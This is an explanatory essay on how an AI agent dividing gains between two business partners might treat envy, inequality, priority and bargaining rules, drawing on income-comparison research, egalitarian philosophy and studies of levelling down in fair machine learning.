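The results don't establish how much of the reaction was envy. The satisfaction index combines satisfaction with pay, satisfaction with the job, and whether people thought their pay was fair relative to others in their department. Some staff may have discovered a legitimate complaint about their pay. Card and colleagues also cite a study in which people were no less happy after their neighbours won the lottery. Perhaps, as Rawls would expect, a colleague's higher salary hurts more than a neighbour's lottery win because it seems to reflect on one's own worth.

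The lack of any benefit above the median suggests that many people feel envy without a matching pride, a pattern Russell's formula can't describe. Ifcher and co-authors found the same pattern in an experiment that asked people how they felt about their own and others' holdings. Participants disliked being "poorer" than others but showed no sign of liking being "richer". They disliked being behind just as much when the points they held were worth no money, so apparently the comparison itself bothered them, not what others could buy.

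Norway unintentionally ran a similar test on the whole country in 2001, when its tax records became easy to search online and anyone could look up anyone else's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. A wider gap could mean that poorer people became less happy, richer people became happier, or both.

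Keeping Ann's earnings from Bo may not help him, because he may already imagine that she earns more than she does. In an experiment reported in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How*, Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025) asked about 6,600 Finns aged 35 to 45 to guess where their income ranked in several groups, and then told most of them their true rank in one group. About 90 percent had underestimated their position in the national distribution, and 70 percent had underestimated it within their occupation. Telling people the truth therefore raised satisfaction with income overall, but participants who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought became less satisfied with their income and less inclined to think it fair.

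Xu and colleagues found weaker and less precise effects on satisfaction with life as a whole. This matters for the agent because Ann's and Bo's scores measure how well their lives are going, and a person can be annoyed about their salary without their life being much different. Research on mental health doesn't yet show how serious the harm is. *Relative income and its relationship with mental health in UK employees*, a systematic review, found that most of the British studies rely on a single question about life satisfaction and very few use a validated measure of psychological distress.

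### Being behind and being far behind

Russell's formula makes Bo's unhappiness grow with the size of the gap. Several studies suggest that people respond more to their rank than to the gap. Card and colleagues found that people's salary rank mattered more than how much less they earned. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) tested both ideas in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, using data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In their most recent survey round, a model based only on how many people ranked above and below fitted best in 79 of the 88 countries they could compare.

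Researchers estimate that moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution, with absolute income unchanged, is associated with a rise of about one point on a ten-point scale of life evaluation. The data are observational, so the link could arise because happier people earn more. The link also disappeared when the researchers adjusted income for household size. They suggest this is because people compare the incomes they hear about, not the adjusted figures, but the result still depends on how one measures income.

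National rank may also partly be a proxy for rank among similar or nearby people. In the Finnish experiment, learning one's rank within a group defined by education, occupation, age or municipality had clear effects, but learning one's rank in the country as a whole had no significant effect.

Suppose instead that Bo is hurt by his rank, so that he loses a fixed amount R whenever he is behind, however far, and that Ann's utility equals her well-being. The sum of utilities is then 42 − R under Steep, 40 − R under Middle and 34 under Level. An agent that maximises the sum will never choose Middle, because narrowing the gap without closing it doesn't change Bo's rank. It will choose Steep if R is below 8 and Level if R is above 8.

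This is probably too extreme for two people who share an office, since it implies that Bo would mind a lead of a tenth of a point as much as a lead of 18. Fonseca and Moro-Egido (2025), in *The Role of Proximity in Social Income Dynamic Comparisons and Well-Being*, found significant effects only where income differences were substantial, which suggests that the size of the gap matters at least somewhat. The gap formula is still a reasonable approximation for the calculations below, but an agent shouldn't assume that halving the gap will halve the pain.

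In the same 109-country study, the link between rank and life evaluation was about 80 percent weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement, which includes volunteering and helping strangers, than in those with the lowest. If civic engagement weakens the link, people's sensitivity to falling behind isn't fixed, and an agent would be wrong to treat Bo's present E as permanent.

### Counting envy without giving it a veto

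An agent can count envy as a cost without treating it as decisive, as it would with noise or inconvenience. The worry that one resentful person could block everyone else's progress applies to a rule that nobody's utility may fall, because Bo's utility falls under Steep when E is above 1/9.

Suppose again that Ann feels no envy, pride or particular concern for Bo, so her utility equals her well-being. The sum of utilities is 30 + 12 − 18E, or 42 − 18E, under Steep and 20 in the status quo. Steep has the higher sum as long as E is below 22/18, or about 1.22, which is eleven times the level at which Bo starts to object.

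| Bo's envy (E) | Status quo | Steep | Middle | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 42 | 40 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 36 | 34 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 32 | 34 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 18.6 | 29.6 | 34 |

Bo's envy has more influence when the agent has other ways to improve on the status quo. The sum is highest for Middle once E passes 1/5 and for Level once E passes 3/4. Whether this is objectionable depends on whether one thinks Ann has any claim to the 13 points she would lose if the agent chose Level instead of Steep.

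It is hard to know what value of E is realistic. In Russell's formula, a one-point gain for Ann hurts Bo E/(1 + E) times as much as a one-point gain of his own would help him. When E is 1.22, this ratio is 0.55. Luttmer's simplest estimate of the corresponding ratio, for the effects of neighbours' incomes and one's own, is about 1. If Bo felt about Ann the way Luttmer's respondents seem to feel about all their neighbours together, Steep would lower the sum of utilities. But Bo presumably compares himself with many other people too, so only part of that reaction would be about Ann. Income also differs from well-being, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

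When Bo's envy is very strong, with E above 1, the sum rises whenever Ann loses a point, even if Bo's own life gets no better. An agent that followed the formula would then be willing to sabotage her work. People who want to count envy could cap E to prevent this, but they would need a reason for the cap other than Bo's own preferences.

### Paying Bo to accept Steep

An agent can also take the cost to Bo seriously by compensating him. Suppose it can move well-being from Ann to Bo one for one, perhaps by giving him part of the income from the legal contract. If it chooses Steep and moves t points, Ann has 30 − t, Bo has 12 + t, and the gap shrinks by 2t. Bo is no worse off than in the status quo if:

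12 + t − E(18 − 2t) ≥ 10

The smallest transfer that satisfies this is t = (18E − 2)/(1 + 2E). When E is 0.5, the transfer is 3.5 points, which leaves Ann with 26.5 and Bo with 15.5. The gap of 11 lowers Bo's utility by 5.5, to exactly 10, and he would prefer the deal with any larger transfer. Ann is still 16.5 points better off than she was.

Transfers like these also make the other options less attractive. If the agent chooses Steep and moves 5 points, the result is (25, 17). Each partner is then one point better off than under Middle, and the gap between them is the same. Moving 9 points gives each of them 21, which is better for both than Level. So if well-being could be transferred one for one, the agent should always take the legal contract, and the partners would only have to argue about how to divide the proceeds.

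Benefits usually can't be transferred so easily. Ann can give Bo money, but not the pleasure of doing work that suits her training. If Bo gains only half a point for every point Ann gives up, the minimum payment at E = 0.5 takes 5.6 points from Ann and leaves them at (24.4, 14.8). Middle would give them (24, 16), which is almost as good for Ann and clearly better for Bo.

A more serious problem is that the payment grows with Bo's envy. When E is 1, he needs about 5.3 points, which leaves him with 17.3 and Ann with 24.7. If Bo had no envy, he would accept Steep at 12, so he would gain more than 5 points by convincing the agent that his E is 1. The payment is capped at 9 points, which would leave the two equal, but below that cap Bo can always get more by sounding more upset.

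The rule also discourages Bo from getting over his envy, because he would lose the whole payment if he reduced it from 0.5 to 0.1. The agent could remove his reasons to exaggerate his envy or hold on to it by basing compensation on what people in his position typically feel, rather than on what he says or does. But the compensation would then be less accurate, since Bo would get too little if he were unusually envious and money he didn't need if he were easygoing.

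### How a government that ignores envy can end up with the same taxes

Tax economists usually find that a government that respects people's concern with their relative position would tax additional income more. *Social Comparisons and Optimal Taxation in a Small Open Economy* describes the increase as typically large, because each person's spending makes others feel poorer.

*Paternalism against Veblen* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2018) compares a government that counts people's wish not to fall behind with one that disregards it. It finds that their rules for taxing additional income are often very similar, and in several cases identical, although one would expect the second government to set lower taxes. In the paper's simulations, the overall levels of tax and redistribution were often similar as well.

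For example, suppose that 30 cents of the value people get from earning an extra euro comes from moving up relative to others, and that everyone compares themselves with the average. The extra euro is worth a full euro to the earner, but it raises the average, which makes other people worse off by 30 cents in total. A government that respects these preferences sets a 30 percent tax so that the earner takes this loss into account.

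The other government doesn't think relative position matters, so it ignores both the 30 cents of harm and the earner's 30 cents of pleasure in moving up. It therefore values the euro at only 70 cents, but people work for it as though it were worth 100. To discourage this wasted effort, it also sets a tax of 30 percent.

The two calculations agree because the harm people do to others is the same size as their own motive to get ahead. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman show that the rules match exactly if everyone cares equally about relative position and compares themselves with the average, provided the government can redistribute freely without distorting people's choices. An earlier version of *Paternalism against Veblen* shows that they also match when people compare themselves only with others of their own type. If the government can't redistribute this freely, some differences remain.

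The argument about envy makes a practical difference for Ann and Bo because they aren't equally concerned with position. Ann has no wish to be ahead of Bo, so an agent that ignores relative position has no wasted effort to correct. It counts only the 42 points of well-being under Steep. An agent that respects Bo's envy also counts a loss to him, and it no longer chooses Steep once E is above 1/5.

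The tax result would be more relevant if both partners were competing for status and the agent were setting the terms on which they could earn more, for instance by deciding how much of each extra fee goes into a shared fund. The agent might then recommend the same contribution whether or not it thought their rivalry should count.

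## The view that inequality is bad even when everyone gains

Suppose Bo gets over his envy. He is pleased with his 12 points under Steep and never thinks about Ann's 30. An agent that counts envy as a harm now has no objection to Steep. Some egalitarians would still object, because they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, even if nobody minds.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separated this view from similar ones. Many people dislike inequality only because of its effects, such as conflict and envy. Others object only when somebody has acted unjustly in bringing it about. To set both concerns aside, Parfit imagined a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows the other exists. If we think it would be better for everyone to be at 140, although the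 average would be lower, envy can't be the reason. We may believe that inequality is bad in itself, or we may just be especially concerned about the people at 100, which is the priority view.

Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Whether this applies to Bo depends on how the gap came about. Many egalitarians wouldn't mind Ann's lead if Bo had turned down the chance to study law, but they would if legal work had simply become more valuable that year. So an agent that took this view would need to know the partners' history as well as their scores.

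A simple way to count inequality as bad is to subtract k points from the total for every point of the gap, where k is a weight that somebody has to choose. Steep then scores 42 − 18k, Middle 40 − 8k and Level 34. These are the earlier sums for Bo's envy with k in place of E, so the agent again switches to Middle at 1/5 and to Level at 3/4. But k is a moral judgement rather than a fact about Bo, so it stays the same even if Bo stops caring about the gap and E falls to zero.

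### The levelling-down objection

Parfit thought that the most serious objection to this view concerns levelling down. With his case of the sighted and the blind, it goes like this:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then getting rid of it makes things better in at least one way, however it happens.
2. In a world where some people are sighted and others are blind, blinding the sighted would get rid of an inequality.
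3. So if inequality is bad in itself, blinding the sighted would make things better in at least one way.
4. Blinding the sighted would not make things better in any way, because it would help nobody.
5. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The objection is that egalitarians have to see something good in blinding people, even though almost all of them also care about how well off people are and can agree that it would be a terrible thing to do. It is not an objection to redistribution. Parfit also imagined that all babies came as twins, one sighted and one blind, and he was inclined to think that surgeons would be justified in moving one eye from each sighted baby to its twin.

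Suppose that in the office example the agent has chosen Steep, and then Ann's main client goes bankrupt. Ann drops from 30 to 12, and Bo gains nothing. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this is good in one respect.

Pluralists, who value both equality and well-being, accept this. They reject the fourth premise and say that levelling down is better in one respect and worse overall. With the formula above, Ann's bankruptcy takes 18 points off the total and 18 off the gap, so the overall score falls by 18(1 − k). As long as k is below 1, an agent using the formula will never level down, and it will accept every Pareto improvement in well-being for Ann and Bo. If k is above 1, the agent should welcome the bankruptcy, and once k passes 1.22 it will turn down Steep even when the only alternative is the status quo. (In a larger group the limit is lower if the agent adds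 up the gaps between every pair of people, because one person's gain can widen many gaps at once.)

The levelling-down objection therefore matters less to the agent's choice than one might expect. A pluralist with k at 0.5 and someone who sees nothing bad in inequality will each leave the sighted alone and regret the bankruptcy. They disagree about whether to choose Steep or Middle, but in that case reducing the gap benefits someone, because Bo gains 4 points.

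The harder problem for pluralists is choosing k. Parfit says that they have no principled way to compare equality with the sum of benefits and can only claim that a particular decision seems right. He asks them to compare a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half the people are at 200 and half are at some lower number, N. When N is 199, the unequal world is clearly better, and when N is 101, most pluralists would prefer the equal one. In between, perhaps from 120 to 150, they may find it hard to say which is better. Under the formula, someone indifferent when N is 120 has a k of 0.25, and someone indifferent when N is 150 has a k of 1. Anyone indifferent at some N in this range would reject Steep, but the range is too wide to settle whether the agent should choose Middle or Level.

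### Can something be worse if it is worse for nobody?

The fourth premise seems obvious because blinding the sighted helps nobody. Temkin thinks this inference relies on an unstated principle that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. He calls this principle the Slogan and argues that we should reject it.

One of his counterexamples, adapted from Parfit, is about future generations. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or save resources and have different children a few years later. Children born under the wasteful policy have poorer lives than the later children would have had, but they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The wasteful policy seems worse although it is worse for nobody. One could reply that the Slogan applies only when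 the same people exist either way, as in Ann and Bo's office.

Temkin's other main example, which compares two afterlives, avoids this reply. In the first, saints and sinners fare as they deserve. In the second, the saints fare at least as well as in the first, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second, yet many people would find something wrong with mass murderers faring better than saints. The philosopher John Broome suggested that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven, never hear about the sinners, and not mind if they did. He also imagines an afterlife that contains only sinners, all faring better than even saints would deserve. Any injustice in this would hardly be bad for the sinners.

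*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, rights and virtue can all matter because of what they do for people, but equality of outcomes cannot. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) argues that the objection doesn't need the Slogan and can rest on a distinction between kinds of impersonal ideals. Someone could then agree with Temkin about the saints and still see nothing good in universal blindness.

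Temkin's examples show that the Slogan isn't self-evident, so citing it isn't enough to refute egalitarians. But the examples are about desert and future people, and it takes a further argument to show that equality also matters even when it is good for no one. For that, Temkin relies on the thought that it is unfair for some people to be blind while others can see. He says of his own position, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." A reader who thinks this unfairness is bad only because of what it does to the blind will probably not be persuaded.

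Someone can also favour Bo without taking a side. In *Narrowly Person-Affecting Axiology*, Adler defends ranking outcomes only by the size and moral weight of each person's gains and losses. He argues that this ranking respects the Pareto principle and, plausibly, favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people when the recipient gains as much as the giver loses.

### Can egalitarians accept every gain for everyone?

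If k is below 1, an agent accepts every Pareto improvement for Ann and Bo. An egalitarian might prefer to give equality a bigger role and make an exception for Pareto improvements. On this view, which Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne call Paretian egalitarianism, the agent promotes equality unless that means refusing a gain that leaves nobody worse off. *On the possibility of Paretian egalitarianism* (2004) shows that this compromise is much more extreme than it sounds.

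Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, sets out the assumptions behind their result. In simplified form:

- An outcome is more just than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off.
- If neither outcome is better in this way, even after people swap positions, the more equal one is more just.
- A perfectly equal outcome is more equal than any unequal one.
- An outcome that is more just than a second one is also more just than anything the second one outranks.

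The ranking also has to cover every conceivable distribution, including ones that the agent can't bring about. Suppose an imaginary outcome gives both partners 12.01. Ann does better under Steep and Bo does better in the imaginary outcome, so neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. The imaginary outcome is perfectly equal, so it is more just than Steep, even though Ann gets nearly 18 points less and Bo gets only a hundredth of a point more.

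Any outcome in which both partners have more than 12.01 is a Pareto improvement on the imaginary outcome, so it must also be more just than Steep. The same steps work for any numbers and any size of group. Whenever the worst-off person in one outcome fares better than the worst-off person in another, we can put an equal outcome between them and conclude that the first is more just. This is maximin, so an egalitarian who started out caring about everyone's relative position ends up judging outcomes only by how well the worst-off person fares.

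Barrett thinks the result is even worse for egalitarians, because the assumptions contradict each other once we add any sensible way of comparing degrees of equality. Suppose four people could have (8, 10, 10, 10) or (9, 9, 99, 999). The first is obviously more equal, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the first should be more just. But giving everyone 8.5 would be more just than (8, 10, 10, 10) because it is perfectly equal, and (9, 9, 99, 999) would be more just still because everyone gains. Each distribution would then be more just than the other. The contradiction can't arise with only two people, since an outcome with a higher minimum and a lower maximum always has a smaller gap, but it could arise if Ann and Bo took on a third partner.

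Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest that egalitarians could avoid the problem by giving up contraction consistency, the assumption that an acceptable option remains acceptable when other options are removed. Suppose the agent discards any option that another option improves on, and then picks the most equal one left. It can choose Steep, an even split at (12.5, 12.5), or a technical contract that suits Bo and gives Ann 13 and Bo 40. Both partners prefer the technical contract to the even split, so the agent discards the split. It then chooses Steep, whose gap of 18 is smaller than the technical contract's 27. If the technical client withdraws, nothing improves on the even split, so the agent chooses the split. Ann loses 17.5 points because the agent no longer has an option it would have rejected anyway. She would have a reason to look for work that suits Bo just to keep such an option available.

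It seems better to weigh equality against well-being, as the formula with k does. This violates the second assumption in the list, because a large enough total can outweigh a gap, but it avoids both maximin and the contradiction. In a different challenge, *Against Equality and Priority*, Huemer (2012) argues that equality has no value in itself. He relies on roughly three premises: whatever is better for everyone is better, a higher total and average with no more inequality is better, and "better than" is transitive. For Ann and Bo, though, the formula satisfies all three whenever k is between 0 and 1, so the argument needs comparisons between worlds that contain different people. An egalitarian could question the premises there.

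### When a gap gives one person power over another

Other egalitarians think this debate is about the wrong thing. In a 1999 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, not to compensate everyone for bad luck. On this relational view, a gap matters when it lets one person dominate another or leaves someone without a say in decisions that affect them. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, similarly argues that we can't tell whose inequalities should concern us until we explain the different ways inequality can be bad.

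Relational egalitarians don't object to inequality between two halves of a world that have never met, because neither half has any power over the other. They can also answer the levelling-down objection. If Ann's lead gives her control over Bo, reducing it makes him freer, so he benefits and it isn't levelling down. They needn't see anything good in blinding the sighted, since the blind gain nothing from it.

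The relational view also draws attention to what happens after everyone has gained. Suppose that the agent weights each partner's well-being by their share of its running costs, which they currently split equally. Under Steep, Ann earns about twice as much as Bo, so she offers to pay two-thirds, and Bo is glad to save the money. A year later, a client proposes an exclusive contract that would take Ann from 30 to 33 and Bo from 12 to 8, because the firm would have to drop his regular customers. With equal weights, the agent would refuse, since the total would fall from 42 to 41. But Ann's weight is now twice Bo's, so the weighted total rises from 72 to 74 and the agent accepts. Bo ends up 2 points below where he started, even though Steep was good for both of them and nobody has broken a rule.

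To predict this, the agent would have to judge whether Ann's higher income will give her control over something Bo depends on, whether she will have opportunities to gain at his expense, and whether he could leave and take his customers with him. If the probability of this outcome is q, Bo's expected score a year later is 12 − 4q, which is below 10 when q is more than 1/2. The agent may not be good at such forecasts. If it is too pessimistic and chooses Middle, Ann loses 6 points to prevent something that would not have happened.

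It may be easier to stop money from turning into control. The partners could agree that their weights stay equal no matter who pays and that Bo's customers belong to him. A relational egalitarian might then accept Steep despite the gap of 18, but object to an arrangement with a gap of only 2 in which Ann decides what work Bo may take on. Some would object even if Ann were certain to be generous, because Bo would still depend on her goodwill, however well off he was expected to be.

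### Levelling down in machine learning

Developers of AI systems sometimes level down without meaning to. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell studied classifiers, which are programs that sort people into categories such as high and low risk. Developers often require a classifier to treat different groups equally by some measure, and otherwise make it as accurate as they can. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this often leads developers to worsen results for the group the system serves better.

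Their main illustration is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The relevant measure is recall, the share of future cancer patients whom the system flags. Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients.

Changing the system's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Suppose that among Black patients just below the cut-off, 10 will develop cancer and 15 won't. Flagging them all corrects 10 errors and creates 15. Catching another 10 cancers means flagging 50 more people, which corrects 10 errors and creates 40. Suppose also that among white patients just above the cut-off, 10 will develop cancer and 8 won't. Removing their flags creates 10 errors and corrects 8.

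| Approach | Recall, white patients | Recall, Black patients | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| Flag some more Black patients | 90% | 80% | 5 |
| Equal recall with the fewest errors | 80% | 80% | 7 |
| Equal recall by flagging more people | 90% | 90% | 35 |

A developer who insists on equal recall and then maximises accuracy will choose 80 percent for both groups. Compared with leaving recall at 90 percent for white patients, this misses ten more cancers among them and catches no more among Black patients. It spares eight healthy white patients a needless scan, but that does not make up for the missed cancers.

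Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each time, results improved for the worse-served group and got worse for the better-served one. They admit that these tests don't prove the losses were unnecessary. Developers usually report only the difference between groups, so it's impossible to tell who has lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. In the example, a minimum of 80 percent would leave white patients at 90 percent and raise Black patients to 80.

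Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Software Fairness Dilemma* that Mittelstadt and colleagues found in the toolkits, but interpreted it differently. They tested eight methods of reducing bias on 44 tasks that used tables of data, such as predicting income or credit risk. Disadvantaged groups gained while privileged groups lost, so they concluded that the methods were zero-sum and didn't level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues call it levelling down when the privileged group's loss does nothing for anyone else, and Chen and colleagues' own follow-up suggests that the losses were often of this kind. When they applied the best method only to the disadvantaged groups, those groups still gained, the privileged groups kept their results, and overall performance was about the same. The share of people who received a favourable decision was only 0.01 higher on average than when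 they applied the method to everyone, though that increase could still matter where a lender has a fixed number of loans to give out.

In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to even out who sees its housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement measures each group's share of the times an ad appears, not how many people see it. If Meta shows an ad 600 times to men and 400 times to women, and the eligible audience is evenly split, it can comply by cutting the men's 600 to 400. When Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without Meta's new system, the system reduced the disparities, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting each ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's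 system did.

A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests another remedy. When ads competed strongly for space, a fairness requirement made men worse off without changing outcomes for women. Requiring the platform to show the important ads as many times as before prevented this.

Evaluations of newer models also show why a small gap between groups is a poor target by itself. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used photographs of celebrities to test models that interpret images. Google's Gemma 3 12B had a gap of only 1.8 points, compared with 7.6 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. But for the group each model served worst, Gemma was right only 65 percent of the time, while Llama was right 81 percent of the time. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), several models that interpret chest X-rays had small gaps but much poorer results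 overall. One established fairness method cut the quality score of the X-ray reports to 9.4, compared with 34.3 for the paper's new method.

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, take an approach much like Paretian egalitarianism. They show that adding a penalty for unfairness during training can produce a model that developers could still improve for one group without making it worse for the others. Their method excludes such models and picks the fairest of the rest. On 102 sets of American census data, it reduced average unfairness to 0.29, from 0.34 for a model that weighted the groups equally, while accuracy stayed at about 76 percent. The developer still has to choose how to measure fairness, and the software offers seven options.

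## The view that the AI should choose the fairest gain on offer

An agent that accepts every gain for everyone still needs a standard of fairness to choose among Steep, Middle and Level, as does a developer who uses Tanji and colleagues' method. Rawls met the same problem when he took an equal division of goods as his starting point. He wrote that there are "indefinitely many ways in which all may be advantaged". Fisher and McClennen (2011) quote this passage in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* and point out that Rawls then looked for a principle that would select just one of them.

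### Three rules and three answers

An agent that adds up the partners' scores will choose Steep. An agent that uses the Nash rule will choose Middle, the option with the largest product of people's gains over the baseline. An agent that uses maximin will choose Level, the option whose worst-off person fares best.

| Option | Total | Product of gains | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 20 | 0 | 10 |
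| Steep | 42 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 12 |
| Middle | 40 | 14 × 6 = 84 | 16 |
| Level | 34 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 17 |

Multiplying the gains amounts to comparing percentage changes. If the agent moves from Steep to Middle, Ann's gain shrinks by 30 percent while Bo's triples, so the product rises. If it moves from Middle to Level, Ann's gain halves while Bo's grows by only a sixth, so the product falls.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a reasonable bargain between two people should meet. No other available bargain should be better for both, and people in identical positions should get the same. The result shouldn't depend on the units used to measure either person's utility, or on options they would have turned down anyway. Nash proved that if the bargainers can also agree to draw lots, only the product rule meets all these conditions.

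The agent needs different information for each rule. To add up scores, it has to know how much a point is worth to each partner. If one of Bo's points were worth two of Ann's, Middle would have a higher total than Steep, 56 to 54. To apply maximin, it has to know which partner is worse off. If it has underestimated Bo's well-being by 2 points under every option, Ann is the worse-off partner under Level, with 17. The worse-off partner under Middle has 18, so Middle becomes the maximin choice.

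The Nash rule requires neither comparison, since doubling all of Bo's numbers doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But its choice depends heavily on the baseline. If Ann could reach 22 by leaving the firm, her gain would be 8 under Steep and 2 under Middle. The products would be 16 and 12, so the agent would choose Steep. Ann would do better because she needs Bo less, which may be how bargaining works but is a strange reason to call the result fair. Fisher and McClennen reject this sort of threat advantage as a basis for justice.

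The Nash rule also doesn't depend on how well off people were to begin with. Suppose Bo had started at 40 instead of 10 and the three options offered the same gains. The agent would still choose Middle, which gives Ann 6 points less than Steep and Bo 4 more, even though Ann is much worse off. It would choose Steep if it maximised the sum or followed maximin. The Nash rule is therefore most attractive when people start from a fair position and the agent has no good way to compare their lives.

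### Rawls's difference principle

Maximin is a simple version of Rawls's difference principle, which says that inequalities in primary goods are just only if they make the prospects of the least advantaged people as good as possible. Primary goods are things that people can use whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls wanted the principle to govern the main institutions of a society, so applying it to the well-being of two people in an office goes beyond what he argued for.

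The principle allows a lot of inequality. If Steep were the only alternative to the status quo, an agent following maximin would take it, because Bo would have 12 instead of 10. If Middle were also available, the agent would choose that instead. It chooses Level only because Level gives the worst-off person one more point than Middle does.

Brian Barry, another political philosopher, found in Rawls a two-stage defence of such inequalities. First, we start from equality, because nobody deserves the talents they were born with. Then we notice that some unequal arrangement would be better for everyone, and conclude that insisting on equality would be irrational. Fisher and McClennen stress that this doesn't justify every unequal arrangement that benefits everyone. The argument supports only the most equal arrangement among those with no alternative that would be better for everyone, and they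 would not accept one in which one group had eight times as much as another.

Rawls was less clear about inequalities that make no difference to the worst-off. Cohen (1995) observes in the notes to *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* that some of Rawls's texts permit only inequalities that help the worst-off, while others permit any that don't harm them. Suppose the agent could change Level so that Ann had 25 and Bo still had 17. An agent that followed the stricter texts would deny Ann the extra 8 points, even though Bo would lose nothing. The more permissive reading corresponds to a rule called leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and so on upwards.

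Both versions give the worst-off person absolute priority, which is hard to defend. When the agent chooses Level over Middle, Ann gets 7 fewer points so that Bo can get 1 more. In a larger group, the others can miss out on far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes a group of people with the same serious chronic illness. One of them, Darsh, also has occasional headaches, so he is slightly worse off. A single pill could either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else. Leximin gives Darsh the pill no matter how many other people there are.

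### The priority view

Parfit's priority view gives extra weight to people who are worse off, but it doesn't always put their interests first. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compared this to breathing at high altitude, where people would struggle just as much if nobody else were lower down.

The usual way to make the view precise is to transform each person's well-being before adding it up:

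Value = g(w_A) + g(w_B)

The function g always rises but gets flatter, so each further point of well-being adds less than the last. Square roots and logarithms have this shape. The strength of the priority depends on which function the agent uses. One way to measure it is by how much more a small benefit counts for someone at 12 than for someone at 24.

| Function | Extra weight at 12 compared with 24 | Choice |
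|---|---|---|
| Well-being itself | 1 | Steep |
| Square root | 1.4 | Steep (8.94, against 8.90 for Middle) |
| Logarithm | 2 | Middle |
| Minus one divided by well-being | 4 | Middle |

If the agent strengthens the priority further by using higher powers of well-being in the last formula, it won't switch to Level until a small benefit counts nearly 5,000 times as much for someone at 12 as for someone at 24. So even someone who cares a great deal about the worse-off has little reason to prefer Level to Middle unless they accept something close to maximin. The choice between Steep and Middle is much closer.

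It isn't clear how much priority the worse off should get. Parfit introduced the view with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. In Parfit's numbers, moving to the suburbs gives the healthy child 25 points and the sick child 9, while moving to the city gives them 20 and 10. Someone who thinks the family should move to the city must accept that 1 point for the sick child outweighs 5 for the healthy one. Square roots and logarithms don't give the sick child enough priority for that, but the last function in the table barely does.

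The priority view is mathematically close to a preference for equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any prioritarian formula can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. But the reasons differ. Prioritarians think that helping Bo matters because of how his own life is going, so they see nothing good in levelling down.

The difference matters in practice when there is a third person whom the agent can't affect. Suppose that Cy, a former partner, has retired, and the agent penalizes inequality by subtracting 0.2 points for every point of the gap between each pair of people. The agent chooses Steep for Ann and Bo if Cy's well-being is 100, and Middle if it is 0. An agent that used a priority formula could ignore Cy's well-being when choosing.

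Prioritarians think the AI should ignore how well off people are if its choice won't affect them, because it would be odd for Ann's and Bo's work to depend on those people. Temkin disagrees, and gives the example of space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people need the minerals. He thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more if those people are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if they are better off, even if their lives are the same in both cases. An AI that accepted Temkin's view would have to decide whose lives to compare with its users' lives, and it is hard to see how far that comparison should extend.

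### Why isn't there a better equal option?

So far the agent has considered only the options it was given. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, thought that defenders of inequality do this too readily. He called the initial equality D1 and the unequal arrangement that is better for everyone D2. He then imagined D3, which is equal and also better for everyone than D1. D3 is better than D2 for people with less talent and worse for people with more. If D3 is possible, we can make everyone better off than in D1 without accepting any inequality.

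Cohen wanted to know why D3 might not be possible. His answer, as Bertram (2009) summarises it in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)*, is that the talented could do the extra work under D3 but are willing to do it only under D2. Their choice is then what prevents equality, rather than any objective barrier, and they should find that choice difficult to justify if they accepted the case for starting from equality.

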